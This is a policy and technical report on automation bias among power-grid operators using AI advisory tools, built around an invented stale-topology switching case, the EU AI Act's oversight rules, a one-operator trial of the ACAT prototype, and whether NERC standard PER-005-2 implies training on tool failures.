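Designers can more easily make rejecting an advisory take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong ones when doing so took extra effort. A tool that accepts a breaker change with one click but requires a form to reject it creates the same problem, and also makes operators justify only their rejections.

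These experiments may overstate how much operators would be misled. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks from their own work. Three of the nine studies with bias also used experts in this way, and they found much weaker evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had little incentive to review the advice properly.

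### A recommendation based on stale topology data

In this invented case, a crew is repairing equipment on Line G, which runs parallel to Line F. At 13:10, Line F carries 210 megawatts against a limit of 300, and Line G carries 30. The device that reports Line G's flow and breaker positions then freezes. At 13:25 the crew opens Line G, and its 30 megawatts move to Line F, whose meter correctly rises to 240.

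At 13:40, a switching tool recommends opening a breaker to take 90 megawatts off Line A. Its network model still has Line G in service, so it predicts that 50 of the 90 will go to Line F and 40 to Line G, leaving Line F at 290 megawatts, safely under its limit. But Line G is out of service, so all 90 would go to Line F, which would then carry 330.

Several of the usual safeguards fail here. A power flow simulation uses the same model and also gives 290. A confidence figure would probably be high, because the tool has a complete set of readings. Deciding before seeing the tool's advice could also mislead the operator, who would consult a network diagram that shows Line G in service. The operator might well arrive at the same breaker change and take the tool's agreement as confirmation.

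Other safeguards could catch the error, but each has a gap:

| Safeguard | What it reveals here | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The display shows the age of each reading behind the advice | Line G's readings are 30 minutes old | A reading that updates on time but is wrong |
| The display compares power arriving at the substation with power leaving | 240 MW arrives, but 270 MW appears to leave | An opened line that had been carrying almost nothing |
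| The display lists the lines the tool assumes are in service | Line G is on the list | An assumption that designers left off the list |
| The operator asks what has changed today and reads the outage log | The crew took Line G out at 13:25 | A change that nobody has logged yet |
| The operator asks why Line F rose by 30 MW at 13:25 | The power came from Line G | A change during a busy period or an earlier shift |
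| The operator phones the crew at Line G | Line G is open | Any case in which nothing prompts the call |

A display can help only with what its designers anticipated, and training relies on the operator remembering to ask. The two remedies also depend on each other, because an operator who sees that a reading is 30 minutes old still has to connect that with the prediction for Line F.

This suggests a rough way to divide a budget. Let s be the share of a tool's errors that leave a sign on the screen, and u the chance that an operator notices the sign, understands it and acts on it. The display then helps operators catch a share s × u of the errors. (Operators will also catch some from the log or by phone, which this leaves out.)

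Suppose the display shows signs of 60% of advisory errors and operators respond correctly to half of those, so they catch 30% of all errors. A better display that showed signs of 80% would raise the share caught to 40%. With the old display, training that raised the correct response rate to 80% would raise it to 48%. Doing both would raise it to 64%, a gain of 34 points, while the separate gains of 10 and 18 points total 28. Each remedy therefore adds more when the other is in place. The same percentage-point improvement also adds more when it is made to the lower of the two rates, the share of errors that show signs or the share of those that operators respond to correctly.

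A utility's engineers can estimate s, the share of wrong recommendations that leave a sign on the screen, by replaying past ones. Its trainers can estimate u, the share of operators who respond to such a sign, by staging these errors in the simulator. If u is already 90%, more training will add little. If s is 20%, most of the errors operators miss leave no sign on the screen.

Few experiments have compared training directly with interface design. In the traffic-light and exam tests by Mozannar and colleagues, lessons did slightly better than on-screen recommendations, but people took the tests before the effects of the lessons could fade, which favoured training.

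### The European Union's oversight rule

The European Union's AI Act assigns duties for both design and training. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the supplier of a high-risk AI system to provide it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations, and to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls "automation bias". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, the company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

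For electricity systems, these duties apply from 2 December 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them from 2 August 2026. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A grid company that retrains its tools every few months will need to know whether retraining counts as a significant change.

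The same regulation weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

The oversight rule may cover few of the tools that advise system operators. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines, explains that a grid tool counts as high-risk only if it is a "safety component" and its user is a company the government has designated as critical. Tools that only inform or optimise do not count as high-risk.

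The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples. Software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or load distribution is high-risk. Demand forecasts are not high-risk, nor is a tool that warns the control centre of a coming outage so that operators can switch loads to prevent it. The Commission reasons that the warning tool only adds to the operator's options, and that a false warning causes no outage.

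That reasoning assumes calibrated reliance. An operator who switches loads because of a false warning could overload another line, and one who relies on the absence of a warning could miss a real problem. The draft is also hard to apply, because another example excludes anomaly detection when a human operator checks the results. None of the examples is a tool that recommends breaker changes, so the company in the Line G case could not be sure whether the rule covered its tool.

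*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on suppliers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. It also identifies difficulties in enforcing a duty to make people aware of the bias. In Skitka's experiment, awareness reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Operators who are fully aware of automation bias could still open the breaker if nothing on the screen showed that Line G was out.

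## What grid operators are taught today

System operators learn to solve grid problems from written procedures, which helps them reject some kinds of bad advice from software. There is no known public example of a drill in which a working tool gives them a plausible but wrong recommendation, although utilities may run such drills without publishing them.

### Solving problems from the operations manual

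*A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) gives the clearest public account of how operators work through a predicted problem. It describes them as relying on set procedures and their own experience. The paper comes from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory with a replica control room.

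In one example, contingency analysis predicts that losing one line would cut the voltage near a large load to 80% of normal. Because the prediction is below 90%, the operations manual gives the operator 15 minutes to act. The operator first looks for nearby equipment that could support the voltage and finds none. The nearest generator is off but available, so the operator asks for it to start. The predicted voltage is still too low, and there are no other generators nearby, so the operator cuts off some customers. Before carrying out a plan, the operator checks that it causes no new problems elsewhere.

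An operator who knows this order has some protection against bad advice. If a tool recommends cutting off customers first, the operator has a reason to question it. But the manual allows any effective remedy that costs nothing, and opening or closing breakers usually costs almost nothing. So the recommendation that would have overloaded Line F, because the tool wrongly treated Line G as in service, would look like good practice.

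### Tools that stop and tools that are wrong

Drills in which a tool stops working teach operators to notice the failure, switch to another method and warn their neighbours. Operators need these drills because they seldom get this practice at work. NERC counted 103 state estimator and contingency analysis outages in three years. If half of the roughly 140 US control centres are primary sites, each had an outage about every two years, and with five crews sharing the shifts, a crew would be on duty for one about every ten years. The true interval could be shorter, because companies don't report every outage, or longer, because NERC also covers Canada.

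A drill for a tool that gives wrong advice has to teach something different from a drill for a stopped tool, because the screen looks normal and there is no obvious moment to change methods. The AutoCAMS students who practised with missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses. A crew that has practised only with stopped tools may likewise assume a tool is right whenever it is running.

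The table grades the public evidence for several kinds of preparation. "Reported" means that the evidence comes from the industry's own account.

| Preparation | Grade | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Solving a predicted violation from procedures | Documented | The laboratory's account of operators' work and its manual |
| Working without contingency analysis | Documented in an experiment | One scenario in the laboratory's simulator |
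| Consulting staff before an AI tool arrives | Reported | The California operator's listening sessions with more than 200 staff |
| Catching a wrong recommendation from a working tool | Not found | None |
| Relearning a tool after engineers retrain it | Not found | None |

The California sessions let staff influence the design of the outage assistant, but that is different from practising with its errors.

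### NERC's advice on AI tools

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024. Its survey drew 47 responses, too few to establish what most control rooms do. The paper predicts that operators will check a tool's recommendations at first, then get used to it and just press the button. This is a forecast about grid operators, but it fits the AutoCAMS results.

The paper's training advice is sound but general, and utilities don't have to follow it. It recommends teaching operators that a tool may not stay as reliable as it has been, and how far to trust its output while still verifying it. A trainer would have to add which reading to verify and when, as with the warnings in AutoCAMS.

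NERC also recommends monitoring a tool's predictions over time, which would give trainers the records they need to write lessons about its weaknesses. NERC's last recommendation is to use high-fidelity simulation, which closely reproduces the real control room. But even in a realistic simulator, operators will practise the habit the paper warns about if the simulated tool is always right.

### One expert and a machine-learning assistant

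Wenskovitch and colleagues tested how an operator might use a machine-learning assistant for contingency analysis. Their tool, ACAT, was trained on many simulated grid conditions. Given a new problem, it searches for a way to move the grid from its present state to a known stable one, and a neural network checks whether the changes would cause further violations. ACAT then displays its recommended actions as text on a large monitor.

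It was an early prototype, at level 3 of 9 for technical readiness. It was trained on a single network with a fixed topology, so a line out for repair could put the grid outside the prototype's operating envelope.

Because of COVID restrictions, the experiment had only one participant, an expert who had never seen ACAT, the test network or its manual. He trained on the first day, then worked through seven scenarios over parts of three days. Three were easy, three were of medium difficulty and one was hard. He did each scenario twice, on different days, once with ACAT's recommendations and once with only the manual and the usual simulation software. He could ignore the tool at any time.

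After each run, he rated his trust from 1 to 5. Over five scenarios, his average ratings were lower for ACAT (1.73 to 2.29) than for the manual (3.00 to 3.33) on every measure. He rated the tool about as reliable, competent and understandable as the manual in the first scenario, but his ratings of the tool fell quickly in the next one. His lowest average rating for understanding the tool was 1.86, for knowing how it would help him make decisions.

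The evidence on workload is mixed. The participant rated his workload as low, with little difference between working with and without the tool. The researchers also measured the variation in time between his heartbeats, which tends to fall as mental effort rises. Of the six scenarios with enough data, the heartbeat data indicated more effort with the tool in three and less in one, while the measures disagreed in the other two.

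He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios. In three of them, he had worked through the scenario with the tool first, so practice may explain why he was faster without it. The fourth is better evidence that the tool slowed him down, because he took nearly twice as long with it even though he had already solved the scenario without it. He said interpreting the recommendations took longer than solving the problem himself. One reason was that ACAT identified places on the network by number, whereas operators know them by name.

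ACAT sometimes led to a better solution. Wenskovitch and colleagues scored each solution by how much it changed the grid, so lower scores were better. In one easy scenario, the plan the operator carried out scored 491 with ACAT and 568 without it, even though he used ACAT on his first attempt. In a medium scenario, he scored 182 with ACAT and 369 without it, but he had already solved that scenario before using the tool. His score also improved, to 285, when he repeated it without ACAT, so practice may explain part of the gain.

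#### Whether his distrust was justified

Wenskovitch and colleagues call his avoidance of the tool disuse, which is only partly fair. ACAT recommended cutting off customers too often, and he solved every scenario without cutting anyone off. It also never proposed some common remedies, such as starting an idle power plant. He was right to reject that advice, and he could do so because he knew that cutting off customers is a last resort.

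He also told the researchers that he hadn't used the tool enough to know how reliable it was. A review of its past recommendations could have shown him.

His other mistakes had little to do with trust in the tool. In one medium scenario with ACAT available, he tested a plan in the simulation software and found that it removed every violation. He then skipped one step on the console that stood in for the live grid, confident that he didn't need it, and some violations remained. Trainers can use this case to teach operators to retest a plan if they change it. He also gave his performance the highest rating in all seven scenarios, so self-ratings would be a poor way to tell who needs more practice.

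In the hard scenario, the simulation software could not produce a contingency analysis, which left him with the manual and, in one run, ACAT. He resolved the problem with ACAT's help available, and the next day he did nearly as well without it. This is close to a drill for a stopped tool, but it also shows another risk. Operators normally check a recommendation with conventional software, so when that software fails, an AI tool that keeps working may be their only source of advice just when its advice is hardest to check. A useful drill would stop the contingency analysis and then have the AI tool give a wrong recommendation.

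The experiment had only one participant, so it can't show how operators in general would respond. He could also often recognise the prototype's errors from his training. The researchers did not plant plausible wrong recommendations, so they did not test whether an expert who rejects crude advice would also catch a subtle error. A tool that fitted local procedures and used familiar names would be easier to accept, but that would be an improvement only if its recommendations were also better.

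### What grid companies and regulators have added

Grid companies publish more about what AI could do for operators than about how to train them. ERCOT expects machine-learning recommendations to help its operators make faster and better-informed decisions. The expert at the Pacific Northwest laboratory found the opposite, though with a much less mature tool. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that the technology's potential will take time to realise and lists five needs that a company must meet first.

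International groups have mostly worked on sharing information. ISON, a group of organisations that run national and regional grids, reported in its *Knowledge Sharing Brief AI in Power Systems* (2024) that research on AI as decision support was still being scoped. CIGRE wrote a long brochure for control room professionals about what AI can do, including how it might help with data overload.

NESO found that support teams usually run the switching simulations, so a person checks the advice before it reaches the control room. But the support team sees the tool's assumptions, while the operator may see only the conclusion. Utilities that work this way should therefore train operators and support teams in the same drills. Otherwise, operators may take the team's approval as proof that someone has checked the topology.

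#### New York's inventory

In September 2026, New York ordered utilities to list their uses of AI within 60 days. The order is the most direct attempt by a US regulator that year to find out what AI utilities use. Walton (2026) calls it an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, but the first stage is an inventory. Regulators have not yet tested any tools or examined any operators under the order.

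New York utilities must report their AI tools twice a year and say whether each uses conventional machine learning or generative AI, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The first reports were due in mid-November. National Grid said it would provide the inventory and pointed to its existing policies on customer data and regulatory compliance. Rory Christian, the commission's chair, said some of the work had already benefited New Yorkers but that "any new tools come with risks".

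The uses that prompted the order are mostly outside the control room. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. Outage modelling is closest to operators' work, because a poor estimate of how many customers will lose power could also distort a demand forecast.

An inventory could show which control rooms have AI tools, but not whether their operators can recognise a wrong output. Asking who acts on each tool's output, and when those people last practised with a wrong one, would help. Reports are also infrequent for this purpose. A forecasting model that engineers retrain every month will go through about six versions between reports, and the operators may not have been briefed on any of them.

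Arizona's regulators have opened their own proceeding on utilities' use of AI. EE Power's *Arizona's AI Docket Previews What Utilities Will Need to Prove* argues that the underlying question is what a utility can show about how a tool behaves, how the utility logs that behaviour, and who answers for the tool's failures. The article expects federal agreement on AI in grid operations to take years and state commissions to move faster. Trainers could use the same logs to find examples of wrong recommendations for drills, because the logs would record what a tool recommended and what happened next.

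## Whether PER-005 requires training on tool failures

PER-005-2 does not expressly require utilities to teach operators how their software fails, and its requirements do not mention alarms, forecasts or recommended actions. But each utility must train its operators for the tasks on its own list. If operators use a tool for one of those tasks, the utility may have to teach them how the tool fails. The strength of that duty depends largely on how the utility words the task.

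### What the standard requires

NERC wrote *Reliability Standard PER-005-2*, and the US regulator FERC approved it and can enforce it. Its main requirements apply to reliability coordinators, transmission operators and balancing authorities (which keep generation matched to demand in their areas).

| Part | What the company must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| R1.1 | List its real-time reliability-related tasks, using "a defined and documented methodology" | Review the list each calendar year |
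| R1.2 and R1.3 | Develop training materials based on the list, and deliver the training | No set frequency |
| R1.4 | Evaluate the training programme and make the changes the evaluation identifies | Each calendar year |
| R3 | Verify that operators can perform each listed task assigned to them | At least once |
| R3.1 | Verify that they can perform a new or modified task | Within six months of the change |
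| R4 | Give emergency training with simulation technology, if the company controls equipment whose overload could destabilise the wider grid | No minimum hours |
| R5 | Train support staff on how their jobs affect the listed tasks | Evaluate each calendar year |

PER-005's timing requirements are loose for software that changes every few months. A company could let almost two years pass between reviews of its task list and still comply, by reviewing it in January of one year and December of the next. It also has to verify an operator's ability to perform each task only once. If it confirmed in 2016 that an operator could relieve an overload, it doesn't have to test that again unless it changes the task, even if the tools have changed completely.

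The simulation requirement calls for technology that replicates the behaviour of the grid, not of the control room's software. A simulator with realistic power flows and no recommendation tool would meet it. The simulator doesn't have to model the company's own network either. FERC addressed this in Order 742 (Federal Register, 2010), which approved the previous version of the standard. All but one of the companies and groups that commented on the question opposed compulsory custom simulators. Several argued that operators could learn general principles on a generic one, and Portland General Electric estimated that a custom one could cost several hundred thousand dollars. FERC accepted their view for the time being. The argument for generic simulators works for power flow, which follows the same physics everywhere, but not for tool failures, which depend on each control room's software and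 data.

### An argument for an implied duty

The case for a duty to teach tool failures has four premises:

1. Operators perform a task on the company's list with the help of a tool.
2. They can't perform the task acceptably without knowing how the tool fails.
3. A systematic approach to training has to identify the knowledge that each listed task requires.
4. The company has to teach the knowledge it identifies.

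If all four are true, PER-005-2 obliges the company to teach its operators how the tool fails.

#### Who decides what the tasks are

The company writes the list, so it can largely decide whether the first premise holds. NERC's *System Personnel Training*, the drafting history of the original standard, shows that the first draft in 2006 came with a generic list of operator tasks. The final standard left the list to each company. A company would still struggle to justify omitting overload relief, because auditors can inspect both the list and the method behind it. But it can leave out the tool by listing the task as "relieve an overload." "Use the switching tool to relieve an overload" can describe the same work, but that wording suggests that someone should study the tool.

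#### Whether the tool is only a means

A company could also argue that the tool is a means of doing the task and not part of it. NERC's guidance includes a sample task in which an operator responds to a violation of an operating limit by following the correct procedure to bring the loading back within normal limits. There is no software in the sample, and an operator can do the task by hand, as the expert in the Pacific Northwest experiment did, so knowing how a tool fails would be useful but not necessary.

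This argument is weaker where the company expects operators to use the tool. In its guidance, NERC suggests defining acceptable performance by how quickly, accurately or well someone does the task. In the Line G case, an operator who accepted the recommendation would relieve Line A but leave Line F carrying 330 megawatts against its normal limit of 300, and so would fail the task by NERC's measure. To avoid this, the operator would need to know that the tool could be working from old breaker positions.

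The sample task also leaves out deciding whether a violation is real, because it starts with one the operator is "given". An operator who redispatched for a false overload would appear to have succeeded. A company that copied the sample's wording could train its operators thoroughly without ever showing them a false overload.

#### What a systematic approach includes

The requirements in PER-005-2 call for "a systematic approach" but do not define it. According to the guidelines attached to the standard, any systematic approach will determine the skills and knowledge a task needs, the training that would provide them, whether the trainee can do the task, and whether the training works. A company can't violate guidance directly. FERC also declined to make one method compulsory, although it called the US Energy Department's handbook "a particularly good and relevant model". Nuclear plants have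 less latitude because the regulation itself defines their systematic approach.

Even so, this premise has strong support. An earlier standard explicitly required continuing training and competent trainers, and its replacement mentioned neither. In Order 742, FERC concluded that companies still had to provide both because they are inherent in any systematic approach to training. Working out what people need to know is at least as basic to that approach as having competent trainers. In Order 693, FERC had already called the approach a proven way to identify tasks and the skills and knowledge necessary to accomplish them (Federal Register, 2007).

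Some companies disputed this reading of the standard. MidAmerican and NV Energy argued that continuing training needed explicit wording to be enforceable. Wisconsin Electric worried that FERC's description of the method would be treated as a checklist of requirements that the standard doesn't contain. NERC promised to reconsider whether to state the rule on trainers explicitly in a later version, but PER-005-2 doesn't state it. A duty to teach tool failures would therefore rest on the same kind of inference as a duty to employ competent trainers, but no FERC ruling specifically endorses a duty to teach tool failures.

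#### What an audit can show

The fourth premise follows fairly directly from the requirements to base training on the task list and to deliver that training. FERC explained in Order 742 that a training plan should address the gap between the skills a task needs and the operator's ability to do it. If a company's own analysis records that operators must know the switching tool can use yesterday's limits, and its course leaves this out, the company has little defence.

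An auditor might never notice that a course left out tool failures, though. A company needs records of who attended, the course title and the date to prove that it delivered the training, and it can use a supervisor's check sheet to prove that operators can do a task. A course called "Relieving overloads" would have the same attendance record whether or not it included a wrong recommendation from a tool. Auditors can ask to see the training materials, but PER-005-2 sets no criteria for judging whether they cover a tool adequately.

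The severity levels reflect the same emphasis on completing steps. Having no task list is a severe violation, and failing to review it each year is a moderate one. No level covers a course that omits something important about a listed task.

PJM made a related complaint before FERC approved PER-005-2. According to FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standard* (2014), PJM wanted accreditation of whole programmes to replace the emphasis on individual records and pieces of training content. FERC answered that companies could use accreditation if their programmes also met every requirement of PER-005-2. Accreditors who knew the control room's tools might notice a missing lesson that an attendance record would not reveal, but only if they looked for it.

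The duty still applies even though weak audit evidence makes it hard to enforce. NERC and its regional organisations can also open investigations, and after an outage they could ask why operators didn't know that a tool might be wrong. But a company that describes its tasks without mentioning tools, and never analyses how the tools fail, could pass a routine audit without teaching its operators anything about tool failures.

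### Three tools under the argument

The argument that PER-005 requires training on tool failures is strongest for a tool that recommends how to relieve an overload. Accepting its recommendation is one way to do a task very close to NERC's sample. If the company's procedure requires operators to consult the tool first, the company can hardly argue that the tool's failures are irrelevant. A company that makes the tool optional has a better defence, as long as its operators can still do the work by hand. That defence weakens as the company hires operators who have never relieved an overload without the tool.

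A demand forecast is harder to replace. Balancing authorities will almost certainly include matching generation to demand in their task lists, and operators can't produce their own forecast in the time available. In the earlier storm example, the forecast was usually far too high when outages were widespread. Operators need to know this to schedule the right amount of generation, so the argument applies to this failure.

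But the argument covers only weaknesses that somebody has found. If engineers have never compared the forecast's errors in different conditions, the company's job analysis will contain nothing specific to teach. PER-005-2 requires an annual evaluation of the training, not of the forecast. The task list also covers only real-time work, such as ordering a plant to start now because the forecast for two hours ahead is high. Someone who uses a day-ahead forecast to approve tomorrow's line repairs is likely to count as support staff. The company has to teach that person how the job affects operators' tasks, which is a narrower subject than how the forecast fails.

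The case for requiring training on tool failures is weakest for an assistant that looks up procedures. NERC's sample task calls for the correct procedure, so an assistant that quoted the wrong one could cause an operator to fail the task. But a company can deal with most such errors by telling operators to open the procedure itself before acting. Operators who do so don't need to know the many ways the assistant can misquote it.

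That rule does not work when the assistant leaves out a procedure that applies. The operator can confirm that the quoted document is accurate and still not know that another one exists. To catch this error, operators need to know that the assistant can omit procedures, and need a second way to search, such as the manual's index. If the company has made the assistant the only practical way to search the manual, the case for a training duty is much stronger.

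### When an update modifies a task

A company has six months to verify its operators' abilities after it modifies a task, but PER-005-2 does not define what counts as a modification. A software update may therefore trigger the deadline at one company and not at another.

The switching tool's errors moved from windy days to calm days after engineers retrained it. If the company's task list says only "relieve overloads", the update doesn't change the task. If the list says "relieve overloads, checking the tool's recommendations on windy days", the company has to rewrite the task, and the six months begin. Because a more detailed list creates more work for the same update, compliance staff have a reason to keep task descriptions vague.

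A better test is whether the update changes what operators must do, look at or know to perform the task. By that test, an update that shifts the tool's errors to calm days modifies the task, but a data refresh that leaves the errors where they were does not. After the shift, operators have to start checking recommendations they used to accept. The text of PER-005-2 is consistent with this test but doesn't require it. Nuclear plants have to revise their training to reflect changes to the plant and its procedures, so they have less reason to argue about whether the task has changed.

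The gap is larger when a vendor updates its model without notice, because PER-005-2 does not require the company to detect such changes. The company's annual evaluation might show an increase in operator errors, but only if someone has noticed them.

Six months is also a long time to leave operators with the wrong habits. In the switching example, the company could meet the deadline exactly and still have about 16 more wrong breaker changes than with the old version.

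### What became of the blackout recommendation

The joint US-Canadian Task Force on the 2003 blackout recommended something much closer to an explicit duty. FERC's *System Personnel Training Reliability Standards* (2010), the proposal that preceded Order 742, quotes its recommendation that NERC require training for operators, IT support staff and their supervisors so that they could "recognize and respond to abnormal automation system activity".

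The phrase "abnormal activity" clearly covers the stopped alarm program in Ohio, and less clearly a forecast that runs as designed but is wrong in an ice storm. Even so, a standard that repeated those words would have made it difficult for a company to leave automation out of its training.

In Order 693, FERC made an existing training standard mandatory and told NERC to base new programmes on a systematic approach. FERC's discussion of operator training did not address the automation recommendation, but FERC told NERC to consider compulsory training for the staff who keep the state estimator, contingency analysis and alarm programs available, up to date and producing usable results. It did not require this training because the effect of these employees on reliability was "not as clear" as that of other support staff.

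In its 2010 proposal, FERC quoted the Task Force as background and proposed changes on other subjects, including training for local control centres. In Order 742, issued that November, FERC praised the new standard as a step towards the Task Force's recommendation on emergency training and directed NERC to write training requirements for local control centres. It left the question of software staff to a later NERC project. A supporting document issued the same day repeated the automation recommendation, again as background.

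NERC eventually decided against including software staff. NERC's *Project 2010-01 Training* describes the draft that became PER-005-2 as "excluding EMS support personnel" (EMS stands for energy management system). According to the 2014 approval order, NERC excluded them because its analysts had found, by May 2013, only two events that involved both the loss of an energy management or SCADA application and a lack of training. FERC accepted the exclusion but told NERC to reassess it if later events did not support it.

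The count of two events is weak evidence about wrong advice because it covered lost applications, so a tool that kept running with an outdated limit would not have appeared in it. The count also depended on investigators recognising poor training as a factor. NERC later counted 220 lost functions from 2018 to 2020, but that count doesn't show how many of those losses better training would have prevented or shortened.

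The exclusion matters in the drill where the switching tool still uses a limit of 300 megawatts for Line C after engineers have cut it to 240. Under PER-005-2, people who determine operating limits are support staff, so the engineer who chose 240 must learn how that work affects operators. The definition does not cover the person who should have entered 240 into the tool, or the people who retrain a forecasting model, though a utility can still choose to train them.

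### Duties under other standards

If another reliability standard requires operators to act when equipment or data fails, the company will struggle to justify leaving that response off its task list. In Order 693, for example, FERC directed NERC to require that operators be told promptly when a failure of protective relays, the devices that detect faults and disconnect equipment, threatens reliability, and that they return the system to a stable state within 30 minutes of being told.

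Utilities can look for similar duties in the standards that cover their monitoring software and train operators to carry them out. Such a duty normally begins once a person or another program has detected the failure, so it does little to help an operator looking at a plausible recommendation that nobody has questioned.

NERC's certification rules are also a poor substitute for training on particular tools. They require companies to staff the main operating positions with certified operators, but operators can use the same certificate at many companies, so it isn't evidence that they know where one company's forecast goes wrong.

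### Whether a revision is coming

There was little sign in August 2026 that NERC would soon revise PER-005-2. The New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards*, which includes changes approved that July, still contained it. The standards that Texas RE listed that month with 2028 enforcement dates concerned power system modelling and cybersecurity.

NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft from 5 August, lists AI tools among the main subjects of the next three years' work, along with cloud technology and large computing loads. That work could eventually lead to a training requirement, but none of the nine projects that NERC expected to finish before it changes its drafting process is about operator training. NERC expects the new process to be fully in place in the second half of 2027, and plans to reconsider many of its other projects then.

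NERC is also postponing its ten-year reviews of existing standards until the new process is ready. FERC approved PER-005-2 in June 2014, and it took effect in the United States in July 2016 under the formula in the standard. Ten years had therefore passed by the time NERC published the draft plan.

A revision would probably take years. Companies and other industry members vote on each draft, and 82% of first ballots and 59% of third ballots failed in 2026. If NERC began a revision at the end of 2027, finished it in a year and won FERC's approval six months later, and companies then had two years to prepare, as they did for PER-005-2, the new rule would take effect in the middle of 2031. Until then, the training advice in NERC's white paper on AI remains voluntary.

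A company can create the duty for itself much sooner by adding a task to its own list. For example:

"When the tool recommends a breaker change, compare the limits and breaker positions it used with those from a source the tool does not use. Within five minutes, accept the change or choose another remedy."

PER-005-2 would then require the company to develop training for this task and verify within six months that its operators could do it. The task's wording includes an action a trainer can observe and a time limit a simulator can record. The wording would remain accurate even if an update changed where the tool makes errors, so the company would need its own rule for briefing crews on the new errors.

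Some compliance managers will object to listing the task, because missing the six-month deadline would be a high-severity violation, the second most serious of NERC's four levels. A company that never listed it would not face the deadline. In that case, trainers can first run the exercise as a voluntary drill and add the task to the list once they know how long it takes to train every crew.
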